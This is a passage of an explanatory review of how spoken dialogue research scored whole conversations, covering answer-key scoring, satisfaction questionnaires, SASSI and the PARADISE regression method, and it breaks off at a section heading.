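# User satisfaction with whole conversations: how spoken dialogue research measured and optimized it

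## Spoken dialogue systems and the problem of scoring a whole conversation

A spoken dialogue system is a computer program that people talk with. In the 1990s and 2000s, these systems typically worked over the telephone, and callers used them to get train times, hear email or book flights. Researchers could count the words that the speech recognizer got wrong and check a single answer against a database, but judging the whole call was harder. Over the following decades, researchers asked callers for ratings, predicted those ratings from call logs, had experts rate calls exchange by exchange, and trained systems to earn better ratings. Developers of language models now face a related problem. The basic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train these models, uses people's choices between two replies to the same text, and nobody rates the whole conversation.

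### What the systems were made of

ITU (2003), a recommendation from the International Telecommunication Union on how to test spoken dialogue services, lists their capabilities as speech recognition and interpretation, dialogue management, and speech output. *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system* (Danieli and Gerbino, 1995) describes an Italian railway timetable service that combined these capabilities. An acoustic front end with a vocabulary of about 800 words turned the telephone signal into a best guess at what the caller had said. A linguistic processor then extracted the meaning as pairs such as "departure city: Torino", and passed on partial results when it could not analyse the whole sentence. The dialogue manager interpreted those pairs in the context of the call so far, decided whether to ask something or query the timetable database, and worded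 the reply, which a speech synthesizer spoke. A dialogue manager's rule for choosing its next action is called its dialogue policy. People wrote the policy for this service by hand, though later researchers had systems learn theirs.

Nearly every call contained errors. In the first trial of the Italian service, the recognizer got 52.1% of words right and the system understood 50.9% of sentences. Speech from the public was harder to recognize than speech from the laboratory. *Data Collection and Performance Evaluation of Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Glass, Polifroni and colleagues, 2000) reported that when MIT opened its telephone weather service, Jupiter, to the public, the word error rate tripled in the first week from about 10% in the laboratory.

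In a call, a turn is one uninterrupted contribution by the system or the user. An exchange is a system turn and the user turn that follows it. A dialogue, or conversation, is all the exchanges from greeting to hang-up.

Because a recognizer can easily return the wrong city, a system needs a way to check its results. With explicit confirmation, the system asks the caller directly whether a result is right. In one of the Italian calls, the caller wanted to go from Torino to Milano, but the recognizer returned Trento instead of Torino, and the system asked whether he wanted to go from Trento to Milano, yes or no. He said no. The system then asked about each city separately, and it needed five questions in all to settle both. With implicit confirmation, the system builds its guess into the next question. A caller who wanted to travel from Milano to Roma was asked, "At which time do you want to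 leave from Merano to Roma?" He replied that no, he wanted to leave from Milano in the evening. That reply corrected the error and supplied the time of travel in one turn, but it was longer and freer than "no", and so harder for the machine to recognize.

Repair consists of the turns spent detecting and fixing such errors. It depends on the user noticing the error. In *The cost of errors in a spoken language system*, Hirschman and Pao (1993) found that users detected the system's misunderstanding in over 85% of cases.

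Builders of a new service also needed recorded conversations to develop the system, but they needed a working system to record those conversations. They usually solved this with a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a hidden person plays part of the system. At MIT, the experimenter listened to the user and typed in the spoken sentences without the hesitations, so there were no recognition errors. For an early system that gave directions around a city, 100 people came to the laboratory and asked questions with a wizard behind the machine. Jupiter, which ran without a wizard, received 570,000 queries from 87,000 calls in three years.

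### Scoring answers against a key

Wizard sessions produced long lists of questions with draft answers, which suggested a way of scoring. From 1990, the research groups in a spoken-language programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested their systems on a shared database of flights, the Air Travel Information System (ATIS). *A Practical Methodology for the Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems* (Boisen and Bates, 1992) describes the procedure. Each test question had a minimum answer, containing the data that a correct reply had to include, and a maximum answer, containing everything that it could reasonably include. For a question about an arrival time, the flight and the time were required, the airline's name was allowed, and the fare was not. A program marked a reply correct if it included everything in the minimum answer and nothing outside the maximum answer. The groups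 also had to agree on about 60 rules of interpretation, such as how to read "the cheapest fare".

The score penalized errors more heavily than silence: a wrong answer cost twice as much as no answer. If *R*, *W* and *N* are the percentages of questions that a system answers rightly, wrongly and not at all, then

score = 100 − (2*W* + *N*) = *R* − *W*,

since the three percentages add up to 100.

The procedure was automatic, took little effort to run on large test sets, and let laboratories compare results directly. Polifroni, Hirschman and colleagues, in *Experiments in Evaluating Interactive Spoken Language Systems* (1992), credited it with speeding up research. They also showed that it could score even a single question wrongly. When a user asked for a flight "by six seat airplane", the system took this to mean before six in the morning and found no flights. No flight met the real request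 either, so the answers matched and the system scored a point for a sentence it had misunderstood.

Dialogue was harder to score because a question such as "What about Continental 1295?" means nothing without the questions and answers before it. Hirschman, Dahl and colleagues, in *Beyond Class A* (1990), found that 145 of 774 ATIS training sentences depended on context. They proposed that testers resynchronize the system after each question by giving it the correct transcript and the display that the original user had seen, so that one mistake could not spoil the next answer. This made context-dependent questions testable, but only by removing the consequences of the system's own behaviour. Polifroni and colleagues noted two years later that the system under test becomes an observer of two sides of a conversation and is no longer a participant.

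In 1991 Bates and Ayuso, in *A Proposal for Incremental Dialogue Evaluation*, argued that it was a mistake to make systems copy a recorded dialogue. They compared it to asking one chess expert to reproduce every move another had made in a past game, since in both chess and conversation many paths lead to the same result. Suppose that a user asks for flights from San Francisco to Atlanta, then for the cheapest one on Monday, then for its fare, then for its restrictions, and that the system fails on the second question. Scored against the recorded dialogue, the system also fails the third and fourth. A live user would not ask those questions after the failure. She might instead say, "Give me the restrictions and fare of the cheapest Monday flight", and have everything she wanted after three questions rather than four, so it is hard to see why that system should be scored as worse.

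As a partial remedy, Bates and Ayuso suggested collecting ten different continuations of the same opening and counting how many each system could handle. This tests flexibility at one point in a dialogue, but not its outcome. A single answer key also stops working when systems differ in style. In *Evaluating Interactive Dialogue Systems* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues noted that no single reference set can serve for a system that replies with a summary, one that asks a question to narrow the request, and one that reads out database values.

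Polifroni and colleagues tried scoring by outcome. Fifteen people each worked through four flight problems, every one with a single correct solution, using two versions of the MIT system. The cautious version answered only when it could analyse the full sentence, while the "robust" version also answered when it understood only part of it. The robust version answered 18% of queries wrongly, against 1% for the cautious version, but its users reached the correct solution in 90% of scenarios, against 70%. On the fourth problem, which concerned fares, the two measures disagreed. The cautious version was slightly ahead by *R* − *W*, 51 to 49, but only 38% of its users solved the problem, against 71% of the robust version's users. The last two percentages each come from only seven or eight people, so they are weak evidence about the two parsers, but they do show that a sum over single answers can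 rank two systems differently from the result of the conversation.

### Two train-timetable agents

Danieli and Gerbino, of the telecommunications laboratory CSELT in Turin, wanted measures that could compare whole dialogue strategies. They kept the recognizer and the language processing fixed and swapped the dialogue manager. One version, which later writers call agent A, confirmed explicitly, and the other, agent B, confirmed implicitly. In March 1993, twenty paid volunteers who had never used a computerized telephone service tested both versions, and in May fifteen CSELT staff members did the same. Picture cards showed them which cities to travel between and what to find out, so that the experimenters could tell whether a call had succeeded. Two experts then reviewed the logs.

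| Trial | Agent | Successful calls | Turns per call | Time per call | Turns spent on repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, volunteers | A (explicit) | 77.6% | 20 | 5 min 15 s | 10.0% |
| March, volunteers | B (implicit) | 51.0% | 11 | 3 min 20 s | 27.0% |
| May, staff | A (explicit) | 96.6% | 21 | 5 min 09 s | 9.5% |
| May, staff | B (implicit) | 83.3% | 11 | 2 min 59 s | 15.0% |

The experts also judged far more of Agent A's utterances appropriate to their context, 77.6% against 49.2% for Agent B in the first trial. Danieli and Gerbino concluded that Agent A was more robust, but its calls had about twice as many turns. In their 1997 paper *PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues pointed out that Danieli and Gerbino could not determine whether A's higher success or B's efficiency mattered more to performance.

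Which system in the table is better depends on what happens after a failed call. If the caller loses only time and rings again until he succeeds, the sensible measure is the average time per call divided by the success rate. For the volunteers, this is about 6 minutes 46 seconds with A and 6 minutes 32 seconds with B, which is practically a tie. For the staff, it is 5 minutes 20 seconds with A and 3 minutes 35 seconds with B, so B is much better. If the caller instead gives up, or goes to the station for the wrong train, A is better in both trials.

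The two agents also differed in more than their style of confirmation. Agent A could tell callers about sleeping cars, fares and reservations, which B could not. A also kept the call going when recognition was poor, whereas B advised the caller to contact a human operator after three requests to repeat. Danieli and Gerbino attributed the length of A's calls to these two differences. Their trials cannot show how much of the gap in length or success came from the style of confirmation alone.

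### What anyone rating a conversation has to decide

Behind the quarrel over A and B lie four decisions: who rates, when, what unit they rate, and how they weigh the parts.

The choice of rater matters because experts, callers and machines have different information. An expert with the log can see what the recognizer returned, and experts can be consistent. When seven members of the MIT group judged 115 question-answer pairs, all seven agreed on 82% of them. But only the caller knows what he wanted. Walker and colleagues observed that task success can be measured objectively in a laboratory, where the experimenter has set the task, but requires subjective judgement in the field. Measures such as duration can be taken from logs without a judge, and ITU (2005), which defines a set of them, presents them as a complement to users' judgements.

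What a rater can know about a conversation depends on when they rate it. Four exchanges into the Torino call, the caller had said "no" twice and the system had still not looked up a train, but by the end he had one. Someone rating the call midway can locate the trouble but doesn't yet know the outcome. A rating given after the hang-up can reflect the outcome, but it may not show where things went wrong.

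Glass and colleagues measured errors in single utterances and added two measures that apply only to a whole dialogue. Query density is the number of new pieces of information that the system correctly understands per user query. Concept efficiency is that number divided by the number of times the user had to offer a piece of information that the system did not yet have. Suppose a caller asks for a flight from Seattle to Chicago on December 27, the system gets the date wrong, and she repeats it. She has made two queries and offered four items to convey three, which gives a density of 1.5 and an efficiency of 0.75. But a single figure for the call doesn't show where the problems occurred. Bell Labs researchers reported this limitation in *Spoken Dialogue Evaluation for the Bell Labs Communicator System* (2002), so they also had untrained raters judge the system's responses turn by turn.

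The hardest part of combining several measures into one score is choosing their weights. The DARPA groups agreed to count a wrong answer as twice as bad as no answer, on the assumption that no answer does less harm. The MIT experiment, in which users did better with the version that took more risks, gives some reason to doubt that ratio, at least where users can spot a wrong answer and ask again. Danieli and Gerbino measured success, length and repair but had no way to weigh them against each other. Walker and colleagues proposed deriving the weights from callers' own ratings, which is the idea behind PARADISE. Danieli and Gerbino had ended their paper with a similar call for methods of evaluating a system's "effectiveness and friendliness from the user's point of view". They had given their callers a questionnaire, but the comments on it went into a separate project report.

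## User satisfaction as a questionnaire score given after the call

Walker and colleagues at AT&T needed a number for each caller's opinion before they could derive weights from callers' ratings. *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1998) defines user satisfaction as users' perceptions of how usable a system is. After each call, the caller answered a multiple-choice questionnaire about it, and the researchers added up the answers.

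### Satisfaction, success, usability and outside judgement

Task success is whether the caller's goal was met by the end of the call, whereas satisfaction is the caller's opinion of the call. Sanders, Le and Garofolo (2002) identified them as separate, crucial measures in their analysis of calls from the DARPA Communicator programme, which evaluated telephone systems for planning trips. The two can differ, and the AT&T group found that users' belief that they had completed a task was sometimes wrong.

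Satisfaction also depends on things that have little to do with the goal. In *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues studied conversations between librarians and library users. Task success and dialogue costs alone did not predict satisfaction well. Including overlapping speech from the parts of the conversation not about the task improved the prediction somewhat, presumably because it reflected rapport.

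Usability is harder to separate from satisfaction, since the AT&T definition uses one to explain the other. In *A New Taxonomy for the Quality of Telephone Services* (2002), Möller tried to clarify the terms. He starts from Ute Jekosch's definition of quality as the result of judging what a person perceives of a thing against what they desire of it. By this definition, a call has quality only in relation to someone who wanted something from it.

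Möller then separates quality elements, which a designer can change, from quality features, the dimensions of the user's perception. A designer can tune a recognizer to get more words right, but cannot know beforehand how much more satisfied callers will be. Because features are perceptions, researchers can measure them only by asking users.

His scheme builds up from features of the speech and the dialogue, such as the intelligibility of the voice and who controls the conversation. Above these come communication efficiency (speed, conciseness and smoothness), comfort (the system's apparent personality and the mental effort required) and task efficiency (success and ease). These contribute to four broader judgements:

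- Usability is how well a service suits its user's requirements, which is mainly a matter of how easy it is to use.
- User satisfaction may result from usability.
- Utility is usability set against the price and other circumstances.
- Acceptability is how readily customers will use the service, and a provider can express it as the number of potential users divided by the size of the target group.

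A caller can therefore be satisfied with a call but never use the service again because it costs too much. Engelbrecht (2009) points out that the AT&T method assumes satisfaction is an adequate measure of a system's overall quality. If Möller is right, it is an adequate measure of the conversation but not of the whole service.

Möller sorted the questions from 12 user studies into his scheme and found at least two questions for every aspect. He also sorted 37 measures that researchers take from logs or from expert judges, and found none that directly measured usability or user satisfaction. The scheme is a set of definitions that he had not tested against data from callers. In a separate case study, parameters logged during calls correlated only weakly with users' judgements, which supports his view that logs cannot replace the questionnaire.

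Someone other than the caller can also rate a call. The patent *System and method for robust evaluation of the user experience*, by Liscombe, Suendermann and colleagues, describes a single "caller experience" score given by expert listeners. The listeners know how the system works, and with training they reach a satisfactory level of agreement with each other, though this doesn't show that the caller would agree with them.

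### The questions and the scale

In the AT&T experiments, people called either ELVIS, which read out email, or TOOT, which gave train times. Each task had its own web page. One ELVIS task was to find the time and place of a meeting in a message from Kim. After the call, the user said on the page whether she had completed the task, entered the details she had obtained, and answered the survey. Here are the eight questions, slightly shortened, with the researchers' labels.

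| Label | Question | What it was meant to capture |
|---|---|---|
| TTS Performance | Was the system easy to understand? | The synthesized voice (text-to-speech) |
| ASR Performance | Did the system understand what you said? | Automatic speech recognition |
| Task Ease | Was it easy to find the message you wanted? | Effort needed to reach the goal |
| Interaction Pace | Was the pace of interaction appropriate? | Tempo of the conversation |
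| User Expertise | Did you know what you could say at each point? | The caller's grasp of the system's limits |
| System Response | How often was the system slow to reply? | Delays before replies |
| Expected Behavior | Did the system work the way you expected? | Match with the caller's expectations |
| Future Use | Would you use it regularly when away from your desk? | Willingness to use it again |

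ELVIS users also answered a ninth question, which compared the system with touch-tone voice mail. Most questions referred to "this conversation" because each person made several calls and the researchers wanted a rating of each call, not a general opinion of the system. Most answers ranged from "almost never" to "almost always", which the researchers converted to whole numbers from 1 to 5. Some questions offered only yes, no or maybe.

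*The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (Hajdinjak and Mihelič, 2006) used the same eight questions for a Slovenian weather service, with totals from 8 to 40. A caller who gives 3 to every question scores 24, as does a caller who gives 5 to four questions and 1 to the other four.

The Communicator evaluations used a shorter form. Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues report in *DARPA Communicator* that callers in 2001 rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with five statements. These covered whether the task was easy, whether the system was easy to understand, whether callers knew what to say, whether the system behaved as expected, and whether they would use it in future. The total ran from 5 to 25. The form omitted the earlier questions on recognition, pace and slow replies, so a slow system lost points only if its slowness affected the caller's other answers.

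The short scale could still be used to detect differences between calls. The 2001 evaluation covered eight systems over six months and produced 1,242 dialogues with completed surveys. Callers who planned trips with several legs were significantly less satisfied than those who planned simple round trips or real journeys of their own. Scores also differed significantly between systems, though many pairs of systems did not differ significantly from each other.

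### Chalk and cheese

Hone and Graham (2000), in *Towards a tool for the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces (SASSI)*, reviewed the questionnaires used for speech systems, including a ten-question survey from the AT&T group that contained all eight questions in the table. They complained that, with minor exceptions, researchers had chosen their questions according to "what seems right at the time", with no basis in theory or sound empirical work. These researchers had also not checked that the answers measured acceptance of the system and not something else, or reported whether the same people would give the same answers on another occasion.

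The most relevant objection to satisfaction scores came from Hone and Graham, who argued that a total is meaningful only if there is evidence that all the items measure the same thing, since "one cannot simply add chalk to cheese". Looking at single items instead doesn't solve the problem, because people interpret the same wording differently. A sound scale has several items for each thing it measures, so that the effects of particular wordings tend to cancel out.

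The standard check is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items it is

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *V*/*S*),

where *V* is the sum of the variances of the separate items and *S* is the variance of the total score. If people's answers to the items are unrelated, *S* equals *V* and alpha is 0. If the answers rise and fall together, *S* is much larger than *V* and alpha approaches 1.

Some evidence suggested that untested totals could mislead. Hone and Graham cite McInnes and colleagues (1999), who gave a large sample of users versions of one interface with perfect, intermediate and low accuracy and found no difference in overall ratings. But Casali, Williges and Dryden (1990) summed twelve adjective scales, such as fast/slow and pleasing/irritating, and each correlated highly with a single scale from acceptable to unacceptable. This at least hints that a total can reflect one underlying attitude.

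A sum of unlike things can also be defended as an index, as a price index combines bread and rent, but an index needs weights, and adding up the answers weights every question equally. The AT&T group set out to learn from callers how much success and delay mattered, but they assumed that an intelligible voice mattered exactly as much as finding the message.

Larsen's *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability* (2003) also found that subjective measures, including those of PARADISE, were mostly ad hoc and rarely validated. Möller wrote that a simple average of ratings in different categories could not serve as the reference for user satisfaction. Hajdinjak and Mihelič proposed summing the scores of only those questions likely to measure the aspect under study. To judge their dialogue manager, they kept the questions on recognition, task ease, slow replies and expected behaviour. They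 chose these based on their own opinion of what the questions measured and on which answers their models could predict, so Hone and Graham's call for evidence still applies.

### SASSI

Hone and Graham instead relied on users' answers to decide which questions belonged together. They collected statements from earlier questionnaires, the research literature and their own experience, balanced positive and negative ones, and put them in random order. After a pilot, they kept 50 statements, such as "the system is unreliable", each with a seven-point scale from strongly agree to strongly disagree.

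Members of the British public returned 226 questionnaires after using eight speech systems: two versions of a voice dialler, a set of in-car controls, two versions of a car stereo and three versions of a telephone banking service. The researchers removed 12 respondents with missing or extreme answers, which left 214. They dropped six statements about the system's voice or messages because one version of the stereo carried out commands without replying.

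Hone and Graham then ran an exploratory factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose answers vary together and attributes each group to one underlying attitude, or factor. A statement's loading on a factor measures how closely its answers follow that factor. They discarded ten statements that loaded on no factor or too evenly on more than one, leaving 34 in six groups.

| Factor | Statements | Example | Alpha |
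|---|---|---|---|
| System Response Accuracy | 9 | "The system makes few errors" | 0.90 |
| Likeability | 9 | "I enjoyed using the system" | 0.91 |
| Cognitive Demand | 5 | "I felt tense using the system" | 0.88 |
| Annoyance | 5 | "The interaction with the system is repetitive" | 0.77 |
| Habitability | 4 | "I always knew what to say to the system" | 0.75 |
| Speed | 2 | "The system responds too slowly" | 0.69 |

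Together the factors accounted for 64.7% of the variance in the answers. Habitability means that the user's idea of how the system works matches how it actually works.

Judging by their wording, the eight AT&T questions fall into several of these groups. The question about being understood belongs with accuracy, the one about knowing what to say with habitability, the one about slow replies with speed, and the one about future use with likeability. If the six factors are real, the AT&T total mixes at least four of them. But the analysis used Varimax rotation, which forces the factors to be uncorrelated, so it cannot rule out that a general liking for the system raises scores on all six.

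Hone and Graham presented SASSI as a first step. They had tested mostly simple command systems and few full dialogues. They had not yet compared the scores with established usability scales, and they did not know whether the scores predicted which systems people would choose. They suggested that if the scores did, regression on those choices could supply the weights for combining the scores into a single total. Fourteen years later, Hone was still calling for a joint effort to turn SASSI into a validated tool that yields a usable score, in *Usability measurement for speech systems* (2014).

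ITU (2003), or recommendation P.851, set out a standard test procedure. It lists the factors that affect a test, such as the user, the task and the acoustic environment, and covers test scenarios and the choice of subjects. It also provides questionnaires for the separate quality dimensions that users perceive. ITU's *Subjective quality evaluation of text-based chatbots* (2022) applies a similar procedure to typed conversation. Participants carry out a realistic, predefined task with the chatbot and give their opinions in a questionnaire.

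### Three difficult callers

A caller who wants a train from Torino may hear the time of a train from Trento and hang up pleased. Her high rating accurately records her satisfaction, even though the call failed. In the AT&T experiments, researchers could catch such a mistake by checking the details callers entered on a web page. The 2001 Communicator evaluation based task completion partly on the caller's own view, so an unnoticed error could count as a success.

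For the 2000 Communicator evaluation, Walker, Passonneau and Boland had annotators compare each caller's itinerary with the assigned one (*Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems*, 2001). Some callers had completed a different trip. Some of these callers might not have noticed the system's mistake, but the transcripts suggested that others had accepted the wrong trip as a rational response to repeated recognition errors. The annotators gave both kinds of caller the same label. A questionnaire might well separate them, since a caller who has given up on correcting the system knows that something went wrong.

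A patient caller and an impatient one can have identical five-minute calls and disagree about whether the pace was appropriate. On Jekosch's definition neither is mistaken, because they wanted different things. Averaging over many callers evens this out, provided that each system gets a similar mix of people. Otherwise, a difference in scores between two systems may be due to their callers. Casali and colleagues found that older people consistently rated speech recognition systems more favourably than younger people did, and Hone and Graham proposed collecting norms for different groups so that evaluators could allow for such differences.

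A third caller never gets his train time and blames himself for speaking unclearly. None of the eight questions is about who was at fault. If he answers that he didn't know what he could say, his total score falls, though he may have meant to criticize himself. If he expected to struggle with a machine, he can truthfully answer that it worked as he expected, and his score rises. An expert reading the log might see that he spoke clearly and the recognizer failed. The expert's judgement would be more useful for repairing the system, but the caller's may better predict whether he calls again.

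### What the rating captures and what it loses

A rating given after the call can capture effects that build up over many turns. Asking a caller to repeat a city may be reasonable when the signal is unclear, but five such requests in a row are exhausting. Callers in SASSI's banking trials could judge whether the interaction was repetitive, whether they had lost track of where they were, and how easily they had recovered from errors. A judge who sees one reply at a time can't assess these things. The caller can also weigh a clumsy opening against a useful result. Hone and Graham (2001) suggested in *Subjective assessment of speech-system interface usability* that such reactions may predict a system's real-world success better than efficiency measures do.

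A single score doesn't show where a call went wrong, as the Bell Labs researchers found, and it is missing for anyone who doesn't answer the questionnaire. The 1,242 dialogues from 2001 include only calls with completed surveys, and those callers received a bonus for completing an itinerary, which gave them a reason to persist that users of an ordinary service don't have. The angriest users may also be the least likely to fill in a questionnaire.

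Missing answers from unhappy callers can reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose that 70 of one system's 100 callers would rate it 20 and the other 30 would rate it 8, while all 100 callers of a rival system would rate it 17. The rival has the higher average, 17 to 16.4. If 20 of the 30 unhappy callers hang up without answering, the first system's average rises to 18.5 and it appears better.

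Walker and colleagues noted that once researchers know how success and costs relate to satisfaction, they can predict the score from those measures and stop collecting ratings. In principle, researchers could also score the calls of people who hung up before answering the questionnaire, but only if the same relation holds for them.

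## PARADISE: satisfaction predicted from task success and dialogue costs

PARADISE (PARAdigm for DIalogue System Evaluation) is a method for estimating how much task success and dialogue costs each contribute to callers' satisfaction. Walker and colleagues published it in 1997, and a review, *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), describes it as still a widely used baseline. People carry out set tasks with one or more systems and rate their satisfaction with each call. The evaluator then measures each call's task success and its costs in length, time and repairs. Linear regression finds the weights with which success and costs best predict the ratings.

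The idea of subtracting costs from success came from earlier work by Walker, one of PARADISE's inventors. In *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning*, she simulated pairs of software agents that furnished a house together by exchanging proposals. She defined performance as the quality of the finished plan minus the effort of agreeing on it, where effort covered messages, inferences and retrievals from memory. Because these are not directly comparable, she gave each its own weight, and her conclusions about which way of talking worked best held only for the weights she had assumed. Walker and colleagues acknowledged in their 1998 paper that this earlier work had not specified how to compute the weights, which PARADISE gets from callers.

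### Separating the task from the talk

An evaluator comparing an agent that confirms every city with one that doesn't needs a definition of success that favours neither. Walker and colleagues define success by the information the agent and user have to exchange, regardless of how they exchange it. They represent this information as an attribute value matrix, a set of attributes paired with their possible values. Their example is a simplified version of the Italian timetable service that covers rush-hour trains between four cities.

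| Attribute | Possible values | Who has to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Departure city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | The system |
| Arrival city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | The system |
| Departure range | Morning, evening | The system |
| Departure time | 6 a.m., 8 a.m., 6 p.m., 8 p.m. | The caller |

Each test scenario has a key that gives the correct value of every attribute. For a caller who wants an evening train from Torino to Milano, the key is Torino, Milano, evening and 8 p.m. The 1997 paper includes a sample call to each agent, adapted from Danieli and Gerbino. The call to agent A, which confirms explicitly, takes 23 utterances, and the call to agent B, which confirms implicitly, takes 10. Both calls end with the same four values, so they have identical matrices and count as equally successful.

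The matrix records only the values at the end of the call. If the system mishears Torino as Trento and the caller corrects it, the matrix is unaffected and the correction counts as a dialogue cost. If nobody corrects it, Trento stays in the matrix and lowers the success score.

Walker and colleagues also apply the matrix to a system that talks a user through repairing an electronic circuit. The attributes include the circuit's identity, the type of fault and whether the user has corrected it, so the matrix treats a physical repair as an exchange of information between user and system. The 1998 version allows an attribute to have several right answers, but an evaluator must still be able to list the possible answers. A call made just to find out what the service can do has no answer key, so PARADISE can't use the matrix to measure its success.

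### Kappa as the measure of success

To measure success over many calls, the evaluator compares each call's matrix with its key and counts the matching values. Walker and colleagues made up results for 100 calls to each agent, roughly following Danieli and Gerbino's findings. Each call had four attributes, so each agent had 400 values. Agent A got 318 right (79.5%), and agent B got 236 right (59%).

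Some of those matches could be luck, since a system that guessed would be right about morning or evening half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P*(A) − *P*(E)) / (1 − *P*(E)).

*P*(A) is the actual agreement, here 0.795 or 0.59, and *P*(E) is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when everything matches and 0 when there is no more agreement than chance would produce. The evaluator can estimate *P*(E) from the keys. If value *i* occurs *t*ᵢ times among the *T* values in the keys, then

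*P*(E) = Σ (*t*ᵢ/*T*)².

Both agents received the same scenarios, so *P*(E) is 0.079 for both. For agent A, kappa is (0.795 − 0.079)/(1 − 0.079) = 0.777, and for agent B it is (0.59 − 0.079)/(1 − 0.079) = 0.555.

Kappa's correction for chance makes attributes of different difficulty comparable. In the invented data, agent A got the departure range right in 85 of 100 calls and the departure city right in only 78. Chance alone would give 50% for the range and 26.5% for the city, so kappa is 0.70 for both. Walker and colleagues therefore argue that kappa allows comparison between agents that perform different tasks. But kappa corrects only for the number of possible values and how often each one occurs. It does not adjust for Torino being easier to confuse with Trento than with Roma over a telephone line.

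Pooling all 14 values in one calculation also inflates kappa for both agents. Walker and colleagues concede in a footnote that this makes *P*(E) too small when the system rarely confuses one attribute with another, since it would hardly ever guess "morning" as the departure city. As one alternative, they suggest calculating kappa for each attribute and averaging the results. On their data, the averages are about 0.70 for agent A and 0.41 for agent B, so agent A's lead grows from 0.22 to 0.29.

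The regression needs a success score, kappa, for each call. To compute it, the 1998 paper takes *P*(A) to be the share of the call's attributes that match the key. With *P*(E) at 0.079, kappa is 1 for a call with all four attributes right, 0.46 for a call with two right, and 0.19 for a call with one right. Danieli and Gerbino had counted each call as either a success or a failure, which gave no credit for partial success.

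### Counting the costs

A cost is any user or system behaviour that should be minimized. Some costs measure efficiency, such as the number of utterances or the elapsed time, and others measure quality, such as the number of repair utterances. Nobody knows before the experiment which costs matter to callers, so the 1998 paper recommends measuring many of them, and the same ones across different tasks.

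Walker and colleagues label each utterance with the attributes it serves and mark whether it is a repair. An utterance that serves *N* attributes contributes 1/*N* of its cost to each. In agent A's sample call, correcting one misheard city takes ten utterances, from the question "Do you want to leave from Trento?" to the caller's confirmation of Milano, so the repair cost is 10. In agent B's call, the caller also corrects one misheard city, but does so in a single utterance, "No, I want to leave from Torino in the evening." This utterance also gives the time of travel, so only half of it counts as repair and the repair cost is 0.5.

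The gap is largely due to the strategies themselves, since explicit confirmation takes more utterances. The counting rules also contribute, because Agent A's check that the caller wants to go to Milano counts as repair even though the recognizer had got Milano right.

### Fitting the weights

Kappa usually lies between 0 and 1, while a call may contain 50 utterances or last 300 seconds. To put the measures on a common scale, PARADISE converts each one to a Z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which a value differs from the average:

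N(*x*) = (*x* − mean of *x*) / (standard deviation of *x*).

The performance of a call is then

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ *w*ᵢ × N(*c*ᵢ),

where the *c*ᵢ are the costs, the *w*ᵢ are their weights and α is the weight on kappa (it has nothing to do with Cronbach's alpha). Because every measure is in standard deviations, the sizes of the weights show how much each measure contributes.

Walker and colleagues demonstrate the fitting on sixteen hypothetical callers, eight for each agent. They made up all the figures in the table below, including the satisfaction ratings.

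| Caller | Agent | Kappa | Repair utterances | All utterances | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 30 | 46 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 30 | 50 | 2 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 30 | 52 | 2 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 20 | 40 | 3 |
| 5 | A | 1 | 10 | 23 | 4 |
| 6 | A | 1 | 36 | 50 | 2 |
| 7 | A | 0.46 | 30 | 75 | 1 |
| 8 | A | 0.19 | 30 | 60 | 1 |
| 9 | B | 1 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | B | 1 | 1 | 15 | 5 |
| 11 | B | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 6 |
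| 12 | B | 1 | 3 | 20 | 5 |
| 13 | B | 0.19 | 18 | 45 | 1 |
| 14 | B | 0.46 | 22 | 50 | 1 |
| 15 | B | 0.19 | 18 | 34 | 2 |
| 16 | B | 0.46 | 18 | 40 | 2 |

Multiple linear regression chooses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual satisfaction. Walker and colleagues first included kappa, total utterances and repair utterances, and found that only kappa and repairs were statistically significant. They then ran a second regression with those two alone, which gave

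Performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repair utterances).

In a linear fit to sixteen made-up data points, the two predictors together accounted for 92% of the variance in satisfaction, so this figure is not evidence of how well PARADISE predicts the satisfaction of real callers.

Hajdinjak and Mihelič pointed out that the evaluator must convert the satisfaction ratings to Z-scores too, a step that Walker and colleagues had not mentioned. The data in the table confirm this, since they give the weights of 0.40 and 0.78 only if the ratings are converted. On the original scale, the weights would be about 0.74 and 1.43. A performance score is therefore a predicted satisfaction Z-score, and Hajdinjak and Mihelič advise converting it back to the original scale. Here the average rating is 2.75 and the standard deviation is 1.84, so the predicted rating is 2.75 + 1.84 × Performance.

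Callers 5 and 11 correspond to the two sample calls. Both calls succeeded, and their kappa of 1 is 0.73 standard deviations above average, which adds 0.29 to each score. Caller 5's ten repair utterances are 0.69 standard deviations below average, which adds 0.54 and brings his score to 0.83. Caller 11's 0.5 repair utterances are 1.47 standard deviations below average, which adds 1.14 and brings his score to 1.43. The predicted ratings are 4.3 and 5.4, and the invented ratings were 4 and 6.

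### Agent A against agent B

Walker and colleagues then used the weights to compare agents A and B, a question that Danieli and Gerbino had left open. Agent B performed better, averaging 0.44 over its eight calls against −0.44 for agent A's eight. The difference did not reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (*p* < 0.07), so Walker and colleagues call it a trend. They add that a larger sample would probably show a significant difference, but the callers were invented, so there is no fact about what a larger sample would show.

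Agent A's greater success adds only 0.10 to its average, while its repairs subtract 0.54. The ranking therefore depends on the repair counts, which average 27 utterances for agent A and 10 for agent B. Danieli and Gerbino's real trials showed the opposite difference. In the first trial, agent B's calls averaged about three repair turns and agent A's about two, even though agent B's calls were shorter. The two papers count repairs differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But if the repair counts had followed the direction of the real trials, agent A would have had both greater success and fewer repairs, and any positive weights would have ranked it higher.

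The example therefore shows how the calculation works, but not which agent was better. Finding that out would have required each caller's rating as well as the measures from their call.

### Why total length dropped out

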